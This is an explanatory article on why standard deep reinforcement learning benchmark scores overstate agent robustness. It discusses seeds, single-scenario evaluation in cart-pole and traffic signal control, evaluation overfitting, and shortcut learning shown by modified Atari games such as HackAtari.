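# Why standard benchmarks overstate the robustness of deep reinforcement learning agents, and how results should be reported

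## What a reported reinforcement learning score measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by acting and receiving numerical feedback on the consequences. The agent acts on an environment, such as a game, a simulated robot, or a computer network. In supervised learning, the more familiar branch, the training data contain a correct answer for every input. A reinforcement learning agent gets no such answers, and Bista (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that the agent's actions also influence the data it later learns from.

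Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers (its weights), to choose an agent's actions. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a widely used software library of environments, lists Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 among the games at which such agents have matched or beaten human players. Papers usually report one average score per environment for each agent. Readers often take a high score as a sign that the agent is robust, loosely meaning that it would also perform well in other settings. Whether the score supports that conclusion depends on how it was produced.

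### One small task

Cart-pole is about the simplest control problem in common use. A cart slides along a frictionless track and carries a hinged pole, which the agent has to keep upright by pushing the cart. Gymnasium's documentation page *Cart Pole* describes the library's version. At each step, the agent observes four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It then pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force and receives a reward of +1.

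An episode is one attempt from start to finish. It ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. The return is the sum of the rewards in the episode, so in cart-pole it equals the number of steps the episode lasted. The environment draws the four starting values at random from a narrow range around zero, so the same agent can get different returns in two episodes.

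An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In cart-pole, the policy can be a neural network that takes in the four numbers and outputs a probability for each push. Training adjusts the network's weights so that pushes that led to higher returns become more likely. A training run is this whole process, from random weights to a finished policy.

A random seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, determines the chance events of a run. In *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026) the seed controls the initial network, the sampling of training data and the randomness of the evaluation, among other things. *GzDRL* (2026) offers a clean demonstration of how much hangs on it. Its researchers trained ten agents on a simulated hovering task with identical settings. The five runs that shared a seed produced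 learning curves that coincided, while the five runs with different seeds spread widely. (Even a fixed seed may not pin everything down, since some computations on graphics processors vary from one execution to the next.)

An algorithm produces a population of agents rather than a single agent. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares an agent to a laboratory rat in a maze, and a fully specified algorithm to a subspecies of rat. Rats differ by birth and experience, and agents differ in their initial weights and the data they encounter. Because of this variation, observing one agent is not enough to describe the algorithm.

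### Two things that performance depends on

The standard cart-pole comes with a particular pole length, a particular gravity and a particular pushing force. A condition is one fixed setting of all such parameters, and the nominal case is the standard, undisturbed setting, in which researchers normally both train and score the agent. Performance then depends on two things, and a simple notation keeps them apart:

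J(run, condition) = the expected return of the policy from one training run, in one condition.

Expected return is the average return over an unlimited number of episodes. The notation here is close to that of Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), who write expected return as J(π; P, r₀) in *RobustRLlib*, where π is the policy, P is the law by which the environment moves from one state to the next, and r₀ is the reward function. They reserve P₀ for the nominal law.

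One can picture the values of J as a table with a row for every training run and a column for every condition. The usual headline score comes from a single column. A researcher trains N agents, lets each finished policy play K episodes in the nominal case, and averages twice:

score = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/K) Σₖ Gᵢₖ ≈ the average over runs of J(run, nominal),

where Gᵢₖ is the return of the i-th policy in its k-th episode. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, followed this pattern in their study of Atari games, with 100 evaluation episodes per run and game, and they found that 3 to 10 runs were prevalent in the field. The practice persists. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ten runs, with episode returns averaged first within each run and then across the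 ten, and it treats runs, rather than episodes, as the independent units.

Averaging over more episodes gives a more precise estimate of J for one policy. *NFQ2.0* (2025), a study of a cart-pole task that includes swinging the pole up, shows why a single episode is not enough: one policy looked fine in its only evaluation during training, then dropped the pole in several additional ones. Averaging over more training runs gives a more precise estimate for the algorithm. Neither kind of repetition measures performance under conditions that were not tested.

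A condition also includes conventions outside the simulated physics, such as the limit on episode length. The older version of cart-pole stops at 200 steps and the current one at 500, so a return of 200 is perfect in the older version but mediocre in the current one. Patterson and colleagues varied the limit in Mountain Car, where a weak car must climb out of a valley. With a shorter limit, the algorithm they tested appeared both better and more consistent because its worst episodes were cut off. The limit also caps the score in cart-pole, so two policies that both reach 500 under nominal conditions score the same, even though one may tolerate much larger disturbances than the other.

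### Four things that go by the name of robustness

In the simplest sense, an algorithm is robust when J(run, nominal) changes little from one training run to the next. This stability across training runs is the only kind of robustness on which the headline experiment collects data, and the mean alone doesn't show it. When Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents on Mountain Car with DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, the mean return was about −425, but the most likely return for a single agent was about −450, and some agents reached −250. Reporting the spread between runs beside the mean gives some evidence about stability, though that evidence is usually limited by the small number of runs.

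Performance under changed conditions is a different property. To measure it, the researcher freezes the policy, so that it gets no further training, and measures J(run, condition) away from the nominal case. A shift is any difference between training and testing conditions. In *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026) tested cart-pole agents under shifts in pole length. They trained ten agents per method and tested each for 30 episodes at every length, including lengths below, inside and above the training range. They chose pole length because very short and very long poles cause different failures, whereas with gravity or pushing force usually only one extreme is hard. Testing only at a middle length would miss both kinds of failure.

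Resistance to an adversary is a stricter requirement than resistance to random noise. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) defines robust reinforcement learning by the worst case, under uncertainty or deliberate attack. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, the aim is to maximise the smallest value of J over a set of possible environments. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) surveys attacks that alter either what the agent observes or how the environment behaves. An agent's average score over random disturbances cannot be lower than its worst score among them, so an agent may pass a test with random noise and still fail against an opponent who chooses the noise.

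A training algorithm can also be robust to tuning, meaning that it still learns well when someone changes its hyperparameters (settings such as the step size of each weight update) or reuses them on a new task. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that even the shape of the distribution of DQN's results changed with the step size and the environment. A headline score obtained at one well-chosen setting doesn't measure this kind of robustness.

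The senses of robustness are easy to confuse because the experiments can look alike. In a section on robustness to environment modifications, *Reliable Policy Iteration* (2025) halves or doubles the gravity, the cart's mass or the pole's mass in cart-pole. It then trains new agents in each altered version, using hyperparameters tuned on the standard one. The results are evidence that the hyperparameters carry over, but they don't show how a policy trained in the standard cart-pole would handle a heavier pole, because the experiment didn't test any policy that way.

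### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. An agent trains in the standard cart-pole, and an episode counts as a success if the pole stays up for all 500 steps. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so J is the probability of success. The researcher tests the frozen policy at four difficulty levels. Level 1 is the nominal case, and each later level adds more delay between observation and push. The third column gives the share of episodes in which the agent would meet each level in deployment.

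| Difficulty level | Success rate | Frequency in deployment | Contribution to expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nominal) | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.570 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| All levels | | 1.00 | 0.820 |

A paper that follows the usual practice would correctly report 0.95, the agent's success rate in the standard cart-pole. In use, the agent will succeed at a rate of 0.82. For someone who must know how it performs when the delay is at its longest, the relevant rate is 0.10.

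The number for deployment needs something that the other two do without, an assumption about frequencies. If the hardest level turned up in 20% of episodes instead of 5%, at the expense of the nominal level, expected success would drop to about 0.69 with no change in the agent at all. The failures are also distributed quite differently from the episodes. Levels 3 and 4 make up 15% of deployment, yet they produce 0.10 of the total failure rate of 0.18, which is more than half. Nobody could work this out from the 0.95, nor from the 0.82 alone. (Measures such as conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen share of the worst cases, exist for readers whose concern is the bad end of the table.)

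### An accurate score and a wide inference

The 0.95 is a sound estimate of performance on level 1, but readers overstate the agent's robustness when they take it as an answer to one of the other questions. Measuring it more carefully would not help. With ten times the episodes and ten times the runs, the estimate might move to 0.947, but it would still describe level 1.

A published case has the same structure. CAGE Challenge 4 is a benchmark in which learned agents defend a simulated company network against a scripted attacker. Scores are negative because defenders are penalized for lost work and unavailable services. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) re-ran the two defenders that the field uses as reference points. KEEP scored −191.34, compared with a published −193.68, and H-MARL Expert scored −131.34, compared with −129.53. Both published scores fell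 inside the intervals the researchers obtained by repeating the evaluation, so the scores were sound reports of performance against the standard attacker.

Rice and colleagues then changed the attacker. The new one has the same actions available but chooses them with different probabilities, so it moves faster towards full control of a machine, spends more of its time there doing damage, and keeps returning to machines it already holds. Against it, KEEP's score fell from −187.32 to −1115.65 and H-MARL's from −136.43 to −842.76, about six times the loss in each case. This attacker follows fixed probabilities and does not search for a particular defender's weaknesses, so the test measures robustness to changed conditions more than robustness to an adversary in the strict sense. Because the attacker was also designed by hand to do harm, the sixfold increase does not estimate the loss under an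 average new attacker, but it does show that the standard score puts little limit on the loss under a different one.

H-MARL beat KEEP under both attackers, so ranking the two by their standard scores would still have given the right order. A ranking can survive a shift that ruins the absolute scores, although two defenders and one alternative attacker are weak evidence that it will. For a physical controller, the absolute scores are what matter. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), a cart-pole study, cautions that training history may be the wrong measure of a control policy, since any physical system adds noise and disturbances and departs from its model.

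### Why one column became the custom

The practice began because results from different laboratories are hard to compare when each laboratory builds its own version of the task. *OpenAI Gym* (2016), which introduced the toolkit that Gymnasium now continues, argued that the field needed good benchmarks for comparing algorithms. The toolkit offered a collection of environments with a common interface, and its website carried scoreboards for all of them. The shared nominal case made scores comparable, and a scoreboard has room for one score per entry. According to the Gymnasium paper, Gym became the de facto standard.

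Training also takes a lot of computation. Agarwal and colleagues cite a figure of more than 1,000 days of GPU time for five runs on each of about 50 Atari games. This explains why papers report so few training runs. It is a weaker explanation for why they report only one test condition, because testing a frozen policy under more conditions requires more episodes but no more training, and episodes take little computation in a fast simulator. The harder obstacle is probably agreeing on which pole lengths, delays or attackers to include in the test. If every laboratory chooses its own, results lose the comparability that shared environments provided.

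## One scenario standing for a whole task

A traffic signal controller decides which streams of vehicles get a green light and for how long. Intersections differ in their lanes, turning lanes, speed limits and hourly traffic, so "traffic signal control" is a large family of control problems. Researchers usually test a new method on a few members of the family, and sometimes on just one. *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues, 2022) calls this task underspecification, because the task's name doesn't specify which environment to use. It calls a single member a point MDP, after the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an environment by its states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. Each member is one condition, and a benchmark's nominal case is the member its designers picked.

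### Picking one member

According to Jayawardana and colleagues, researchers choose the scenario that represents a task in three ways. Some choose more or less arbitrarily, as often happens with intersections. Others use a "generic" scenario with the task's typical features, such as a model of typical cancer progression for an agent that designs chemotherapy. Still others simplify the task, for example by training an agent to optimise chemical reactions with instruments that never make errors.

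Simplifying a task usually removes what made it difficult, so a method scores higher on the simplified version than it would on most of the family. To check this, the researchers built small families from three control tasks: Quad, in which a simulated quadcopter flies through a two-dimensional obstacle course; Pendulum, in which the agent must swing a pendulum upright; and Swimmer, in which a three-link robot moves through a viscous fluid. Each family had five members, which differed in the length of the obstacles, the mass and length of the pendulum, or the size of the robot's segments. One member was the easiest version, and another had the average parameters of the other four. The researchers confirmed that every member was solvable, then trained three common algorithms (PPO, TRPO and TD3) from scratch on each.

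Agents generally scored better on the simplified scenarios. In Quad, the simplified course also hid a difference between PPO and TRPO. They did equally well on it, but on another course PPO scored about 0.75 higher, on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal.

PPO failed on some members of a task family but had no trouble with the others. It did not reach the goal on two of the five Quad courses, where it kept crashing into the same obstacle, and it also failed on one member each of Pendulum and Swimmer. Jayawardana and colleagues offer two explanations. A narrower course requires more specific actions, which the agent is less likely to find by trial and error. The designers may also have fitted the reward to the standard version of the task. Pendulum's reward penalizes high torque, and a penalty that works for a light pendulum may discourage the torque a heavy one needs.

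### Scoring a whole family

Their alternative is to score a method on all members and weight each one by its importance. For a method R and a task T with a set U of members, they define overall performance as

E(R, T) = Σᵢ sᵢ pᵢ, summed over every member i in U,

where sᵢ is the normalised score of R on member i, and pᵢ is the weight of that member. The weights can express how common a member is, or how much it matters: a traffic engineer may care more about a busy urban intersection than a suburban one. The definition takes the weights as given. To obtain each sᵢ, the researcher trains the method afresh on member i and scores it there.

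For traffic signals, the researchers used six controllers from RESCO, an established benchmark. Four learn: IDQN, IPPO, MPLight, and a version of MPLight with extra sensor data. The other two follow rules. The fixed-time controller repeats a preset cycle, which the researchers fine-tuned, and the max-pressure controller picks the green lights with the highest pressure, roughly the build-up of vehicles upstream compared with downstream.

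They built the family from map and traffic data for Salt Lake City, describing each intersection by six features such as lane count, speed limit and inflow. The main text gives the number of unique intersections as 164 and an appendix gives it as 345, probably because many real intersections share the same description. Each kind of intersection is weighted by how often it occurs in the city. The score is the average delay per vehicle relative to an untuned fixed-time controller, so anything above 1 is worse than that controller.

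For comparison, all six methods were re-run on a single RESCO intersection from Ingolstadt, Germany, and those results were treated as the reported scores. IPPO scored 0.84 there, which made it look like a good method, but it scored about 1.7 over the Salt Lake City family, the worst of the six. Both rule-based controllers beat all four learned ones on that family, although the fixed-time controller had looked weak on the Ingolstadt intersection.

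The jump from 0.84 to 1.7 compares one German intersection with a family of intersections in Salt Lake City, so it doesn't estimate the error from picking a typical Salt Lake City intersection. Differences within the city are better evidence that results depend on the chosen scenario. The scores of all four learned methods varied widely between its intersections, while those of the two rule-based controllers varied less. A researcher could therefore have reached quite different conclusions by choosing a different intersection in the same city.

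The results also don't settle whether learned controllers work, and Jayawardana and colleagues warn against using them to decide that. Some later results favour learning. In *LightSim* (2026), which introduces a fast traffic simulator, the learning algorithm DQN beat both fixed-time and max-pressure control at every demand level tested. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) compared a learned controller with actuated control, a common method that extends or ends a green light when detectors register vehicles. At one simulated intersection, with traffic like that in training, the learned controller cut average delay by 11% to 32%, depending on the direction of travel. These results also come from particular scenarios, so they don't overturn the Salt Lake City ranking, but they make it hard to generalise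 from that ranking to all learned controllers.

### The same problem in standard benchmarks

Traffic may be an unusually varied task, so Jayawardana and colleagues also built larger families from three standard control tasks using CARL, a benchmark suite that lets researchers change physical parameters such as gravity and mass. They included every combination of a few values per parameter, weighted all members equally, and again trained each algorithm separately on each member.

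| Task | Parameters varied | Members | Result on the standard version | Result over the family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Pole length, pole mass, cart mass, force, gravity | 576 | PPO, TRPO, DQN and ARS tie with perfect scores | PPO first, then TRPO, DQN, ARS |
| Pendulum | Mass, length, gravity | 180 | TRPO first | SAC first |
| Half-cheetah (a running robot) | Gravity, torso mass, friction | 120 | SAC first, then TRPO, PPO, TD3 | SAC first, then TRPO, TD3, PPO |

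In the cart-pole family, PPO solved 61% of members optimally and TRPO 56%, and all four algorithms struggled on nearly 17%. Some of that 17% may be impossible for any controller, because the carts, poles and forces each vary by a factor of 100. The paper reports checking that the smaller families are solvable, but it reports no such check for all 576 combinations in this one. Impossible members lower every algorithm's average, but they can't cause the differences between algorithms.

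The ranking changes least on half-cheetah, where only third and fourth place swap. The researchers suspect that varying more parameters would have produced larger differences.

Researchers often test on a suite of tasks to avoid depending on one environment, but a suite usually contains only one version of each task. Jayawardana and colleagues formed every possible suite from one version each of the pendulum, half-cheetah and Mountain Car tasks. SAC ranked first in 43% of these suites, TRPO in 26%, PPO in 19% and TD3 in 12%. The default versions rank the algorithms in the same order, so they were a fair guide here to which algorithm wins most often, but an algorithm other than SAC ranked first in more than half of the suites.

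### Retraining for each member and freezing one policy

All of these experiments retrain the algorithm for each member, as *Reliable Policy Iteration* did with its altered cart-poles. They therefore test whether an algorithm's reported advantage holds across the task, and leave open how a frozen policy would fare. One can picture both kinds of test on a grid with a row for each training condition and a column for each test condition. Every cell holds

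J(trained in c, tested in d) = the expected return in condition d of a policy trained in condition c.

The usual headline score is a single cell on the diagonal, where c and d are both the nominal case. The score over a family is a weighted average of the diagonal. Testing a frozen policy covers one row, because c stays fixed while d changes. An algorithm could do well on the whole diagonal even if each of its policies fails when d is one column away from c.

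Which part of the grid matters depends on how people will use the method. A city that can train a separate controller for every intersection needs the results on the diagonal, whereas a manufacturer that ships one policy in every robot needs those along a row. Jayawardana and colleagues consider only problems where separate training is possible and may work better than training one policy for all. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a position paper, gives some support for that choice, noting that agents able to generalise are often suboptimal on individual environments.

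Schaarschmidt, Fricke and Yoneki (2019), in *Wield*, measured both on device placement, the problem of deciding which processor should run each part of a neural network so that the network trains quickly. In what they called "blackbox" mode, a learned placer trains and is scored on the same network. In "generalization" mode, the networks differ. They tested an existing placer from TensorFlow, a machine learning library. On one fixed network, it cut the running time by more than 70% with each of ten random seeds. When they varied the network slightly and retrained the placer for each of six variants, the best placements it found cut the running time by 34% on average.

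They then ran the final model from each of six variants on all six. Only 22% of the 36 combinations saved at least 30%, and the models often put the whole network on a single processor. The low figure reflects both poor transfer between variants and drift, as some models had moved away from good placements during their own training. Drift does little harm when the placer is used to search for a placement, because the user can keep the best one and discard the policy, but it matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to reuse the policy.

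The same distinction appears in traffic signal control. Kwesiga and colleagues trained one controller on a single traffic pattern and another on three, then tested both, without retraining, on patterns not used to train either. On a pattern similar to its training data, the first controller still beat actuated control on most movements. On the least similar pattern, it caused longer delays than actuated control for eastbound traffic. The controller trained on three patterns beat actuated control on most movements there, though not on two left turns with little traffic. On the pattern used to train both, the two controllers performed about equally, so the broader training did little harm to performance in this case. These tests changed the demand but kept the intersection fixed, so they cover only part of the Salt Lake City family.

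### Evaluation overfitting

The concern is older than deep reinforcement learning. In a 2009 workshop paper, *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues objected to presenting tuned scores from a small set of environments. They developed the argument in 2011. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* defines evaluation overfitting as performing well in an evaluation but not on the target distribution, the range of situations that the evaluation should represent.

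In supervised learning, a model can fit its training data too closely, so researchers evaluate it on separate test data. This danger is smaller in reinforcement learning, where researchers usually have a simulator that produces unlimited fresh data. But the simulator also lets them try any number of settings on the same environment they will use for the test, so they can end up tailoring the learning algorithm to that environment, often without meaning to. In the extreme case, someone could beat every algorithm that learns to solve Mountain Car by submitting one that already contains the known best policy and learns nothing.

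Whiteson and colleagues distinguish overfitting from legitimate specialisation. Fitting an algorithm to its target distribution is desirable, even if it then fails elsewhere. Overfitting means fitting it to the evaluation at the expense of the target. A paper can therefore test on a single intersection if it claims only to control that intersection, but not if its title and conclusions are about traffic signals in general.

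They proposed testing on a generalised environment, G = ⟨Θ, μ⟩, where Θ is a set of environments and μ gives the probability of drawing each one (the weights pᵢ play the same role in the sum that Jayawardana and colleagues later used). To show what such a test can reveal, they compared versions of a learning algorithm that divides the range of each observed quantity into tiles. One version had to work out the range for itself, which is no advantage on a single environment because a designer can look the range up. On 100 test environments with different ranges, it clearly beat a version with one wide fixed range and roughly matched a version that was given the correct range each time. They acknowledge that they designed this comparison to favour adaptation. Their agents learned afresh in each test environment, so the 2011 proposal concerns the diagonal of the grid.

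### What has changed since 2022

Practice has changed most in contextual reinforcement learning, which studies families of environments. Each environment in a family is identified by its context, a set of parameters such as gravity or friction. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) follows what it describes as a standard protocol, with 20 contexts for training, 20 for testing within chosen ranges and 20 for testing outside them, and ten episodes per context. Mráz and Biedenkapp have extended CARL with contexts that change over time. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) supplements a small set of training contexts with artificial data for nearby ones.

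The most ambitious family of tasks, *IntersectionZoo* (Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues, 2024), models 16,334 signalised intersections in ten US cities, with about a million traffic scenarios. Its agents drive cars and try to reduce emissions from all traffic at an intersection, including human-driven cars. A single policy has to handle many intersections. Four popular algorithms trained and tested on Salt Lake City's intersections each did no better than a model of human driving in many cases, and the same happened with Atlanta's. The two stronger algorithms also did poorly when trained in Salt Lake City and tested in Atlanta. These results concern rows of the grid, or policies trained across many conditions at once, so they don't show whether the 2022 rankings of retrained algorithms would hold up.

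Ordinary signal-control papers have changed less. Kwesiga and colleagues write that many studies still train and test on identical or narrowly defined traffic. *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2026) compares five learned controllers on an artificial grid and a network from Ingolstadt. This is a broader test than a single intersection, but it still covers only two networks.

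A large family can also be less varied than it looks. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, studied environments that are supposed to test whether an agent can infer hidden conditions. In one of them, a hidden wind pushes the agent across a grid. They calculated how much knowing the wind would improve predictions of the agent's next position. The value was 0.871 when they counted all interior positions equally, but 0.077 when they used the positions the agent visited and the winds likely at each. The agent had mostly drifted downwind, so its position already indicated the wind. They moved the agent at random and trained no policies, so a trained agent might produce a different value. Still, researchers can't assume that randomising a parameter tests whether an agent can cope with it.

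### Comparability, weights and cost

The best argument for a fixed scenario is comparability. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) tests all its controllers on identical traffic demand to make the comparison fair, which is right within one experiment. But a published list of 164 intersections is just as fixed as a single intersection, and Jayawardana and colleagues recommend publishing the selected members so that results stay comparable. Because designers can tune their methods to a public list, Whiteson and colleagues also proposed a secret version, in which a trusted third party keeps the test environments hidden. They thought this was practical for competitions but probably infeasible for comparing papers over many years.

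The weights are a harder problem, because choosing them is a judgement that can decide which method wins. Jayawardana and colleagues drew five random sets of weights for the 576 cart-poles. PPO came first under one set and last under another. Engineers in New York and Salt Lake City could reasonably use different weights and recommend different methods. Reporting a single scenario doesn't avoid this judgement, since it gives one member a weight of 1 and all the others 0. But a researcher who reports on a family has to state the weights, so a reader who disagrees with them can recalculate the result from the individual scores.

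Averaging also requires scores on a common scale. Whiteson and colleagues point out that Mountain Car's reward of −1 per step could equally be −1000, which would make that environment dominate any average without changing any agent's behaviour. Normalising against a baseline controller helps, but choosing the baseline is another judgement. They propose instead counting how often one agent beats another on the same environment, which needs no common scale but ignores the size of each win.

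Testing every member also takes a lot of computation. Training four learned controllers on 164 intersections takes 656 training runs, even with only one run for each combination. Real systems can be even more demanding: Schaarschmidt and colleagues spent $5,000 on cloud computing to assess a single device placer. Testing on a sample takes less computation, and Jayawardana and colleagues compared three ways of choosing one: random sampling with replacement, random sampling without replacement, and k-means clustering, in which they grouped similar members, tested one real member from each group, and gave it the weight of the whole group.

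Clustering generally worked best, but for traffic signals it needed about half the family, or 82 intersections per method, before the estimates were reasonably accurate. Sampling with replacement gave reasonable estimates on average, but they varied a lot between samples. Sampling without replacement overestimated the methods' performance when the intersections where they failed were rare, and underestimated it when those intersections were common. This is probably because the procedure favours common intersections twice, first in the draw and again in the weights.

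No sampling rule was best in every case. Clustering becomes inefficient when many features describe each member, so Jayawardana and colleagues recommend sampling with replacement in that situation. The ideal choice would be the members with the largest contributions to the total, sᵢpᵢ, but the scores are unknown until agents have been trained. They suggest that specialists can supply part of the missing information. For example, traffic engineers already expect trouble at intersections with short approach lanes and heavy inflow.

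## Policies that exploit regularities of the training environment

It is hard to predict which features of an environment a trained policy depends on, because the policy may depend on something that nobody regarded as part of the task. Such a policy can fail on a version of the task that is as easy as the original, or even easier.

### Two cues, one score

In the Atari game Pong, the agent controls the right-hand paddle, and the game moves the left-hand one by a fixed rule, up if the ball is above it and down if the ball is below. The height of the left paddle is therefore a good indication of the height of the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that agents trained on Pong estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, and that they play worse when the opponent is hidden or moves differently.

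The problem starts with two features that move together in training. The ball matters to the task, and the opponent's paddle merely accompanies it. A policy that follows the ball and a policy that follows the paddle then choose nearly the same actions and collect nearly the same reward, so training has little reason to favour the ball. The network may settle on whichever cue is easier to learn. (The paddle is larger and slower than the ball, which might be why it wins, but that is a guess.) Evaluation in the nominal case repeats the same correlation, so

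J(ball policy, nominal) ≈ J(paddle policy, nominal).

More episodes or training runs won't distinguish the two, because the opponent follows the ball in all of them. The scores diverge only when a researcher changes the game so that the opponent's paddle no longer follows the ball.

Researchers call this shortcut learning. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), which studies robots that follow instructions, defines it as exploiting a correlation that is easier to learn than the intended rule, and therefore failing under a shift. For example, a robot may associate a task with a particular scene or camera position. *HackAtari* (2024) equates shortcut learning in reinforcement learning with goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The two overlap, but the Pong agent does not show goal misgeneralisation, because it pursues the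 right goal while relying on the wrong cue.

A shortcut is hard to find by inspecting the network. Importance maps highlight the parts of an image that most influence an agent's action, and for Pong agents they highlight the ball and both paddles. Blüml and colleagues point out that a viewer could easily conclude that the agent is using everything it should.

### Editing the games' memory

HackAtari is a set of modified Atari games for exposing such dependencies. The original source code is proprietary, so HackAtari changes values in the console's memory while the game runs. In Pong, it uses the ball's horizontal speed, which is stored in memory, to tell when the ball is moving towards the agent. During that time it keeps resetting the opponent's vertical position to its previous value, so the opponent stands still until the agent has hit the ball. The agent's task is unchanged, and the opponent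 is if anything easier to beat.

The first release had 50 variations on 16 games, and the 2025 version has more than 224 on more than 33 games. Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 17 of the games, with one to four variations of each. The appendix lists 32 variations in total, though the main text gives both 30 and 32. They tested DQN and three algorithms derived from it (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA, an algorithm designed for training on many machines at once. Most of the agents came from public repositories, but the researchers trained the PPO agents themselves. All the agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games only. The researchers froze the policies and ran 30 episodes of each version.

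The table gives some of their results, along with the scores of the people they recruited for comparison. Each agent's score is an interquartile mean, the mean of the middle half of the results. Each human score is the average of the individual people's interquartile means. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Game and change | PPO, original → changed | IMPALA, original → changed | People, original → changed |
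|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | 18 (14 to 19) → −15 (−17 to −13) | 9 (7 to 11) → 6 (1 to 10) | −15 (−18 to −10) → −12 (−17 to −6) |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 (30 to 31) → 8 (0 to 20) | 33 (33 to 33) → 35 (29 to 38) | 18 (12 to 22) → 36 (32 to 39) |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 (12,275 to 14,243) → 0 (0 to 0) | 6,244 (4,200 to 8,181) → 0 (0 to 0) | 460 (200 to 791) → 2,431 (1,616 to 3,414) |
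| Breakout: red paddle and ball | 391 (366 to 409) → 4 (3 to 6) | 303 (245 to 350) → 76 (59 to 121) | 8 (3 to 14) → 10 (4 to 19) |
| Space Invaders: shields three pixels to the right | 1,406 (1,179 to 1,668) → 1,158 (919 to 1,385) | 11,514 (5,439 to 19,878) → 8,252 (4,306 to 13,849) | 238 (148 to 338) → 287 (175 to 436) |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 (6,684 to 7,600) → 357 (291 to 438) | 3,652 (3,089 to 4,212) → 631 (527 to 744) | 997 (518 to 1,492) → 674 (305 to 1,206) |

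Every algorithm lost performance over the whole set. Some of the changes to the games were tiny. Moving the shields in Space Invaders by one pixel, which a person might not notice, cut DQN's score from 4,173 (2,305 to 7,020) to 1,314 (949 to 2,302), though PPO's score didn't fall.

The intervals may understate the uncertainty. They rest on three seeds, which the researchers describe in one place as evaluation seeds and in another as separately trained agents. If they are evaluation seeds, the intervals leave out the differences between training runs. Still, an unlucky seed is unlikely to explain a fall from 391 to 4.

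### The agents that held up better

IMPALA lost only three points in Pong and did as well as before in Freeway, but it lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games used in the comparison with people. Its average over all the variations was still above the human reference, which is the score of expert players on the original games, because it had started so far ahead.

Blüml and colleagues suggest that several features of IMPALA's training algorithm may explain why it did better, but IMPALA also uses a more complex network than the standard one, and they ran no experiment to separate the two explanations. According to their main text, every other pixel-based agent uses the standard network, but according to an appendix, PPO uses one like IMPALA's. If the appendix is right, the network is a less likely explanation.

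SCoBots lost the least performance, about 20% overall, and less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. These agents work from a description of the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels and choose actions with decision trees. Object-based agents in general coped well with changes of colour, as one would expect, but most changes to the gameplay still reduced their performance a lot. Evidently an agent given the objects' positions can still rely on the wrong object.

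The same kind of simplification can raise or lower scores, depending on the agent and the details of the change. When the flying enemies in the shooting game StarGunner stayed still, DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031, while PPO's fell from 29,288 to 4,244. PPO also scored higher in a second version of Freeway with stopped cars (39) than in the original game (31).

### The comparison with people

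To check that the changes made the games easier, the researchers recruited 160 people online and analysed the results of 128, leaving out those who hadn't finished, had stopped playing properly or had reported technical problems. (The main text also mentions 134 people.) Each person practised the original version of one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played one variation for 15 minutes.

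People improved on 13 of the games. They did slightly worse on BankHeist, where the variation replaces two banks with police cars, and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man, where it uses a new maze. Blüml and colleagues conclude that all 15 variations are simplifications, but the Ms. Pac-Man result doesn't support that, although the agents lost a much larger share of their scores there than people did.

The comparison measures relative change after subtracting the score of random play:

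change = [(variation − random on variation) − (original − random on original)] / |original − random on original|.

Random play in Pong scores about −20.6 in both versions, so PPO's fall from 18 to −15 is a change of −85%, and IMPALA's loss of three points is a change of −10%. People gained three points, from about −15 to −12, which counts as +55% because they started so close to random play. The formula measures whether each player got better or worse, but it is a poor guide to who plays better. On the modified Pong, people still lost heavily, and IMPALA scored far higher than they did.

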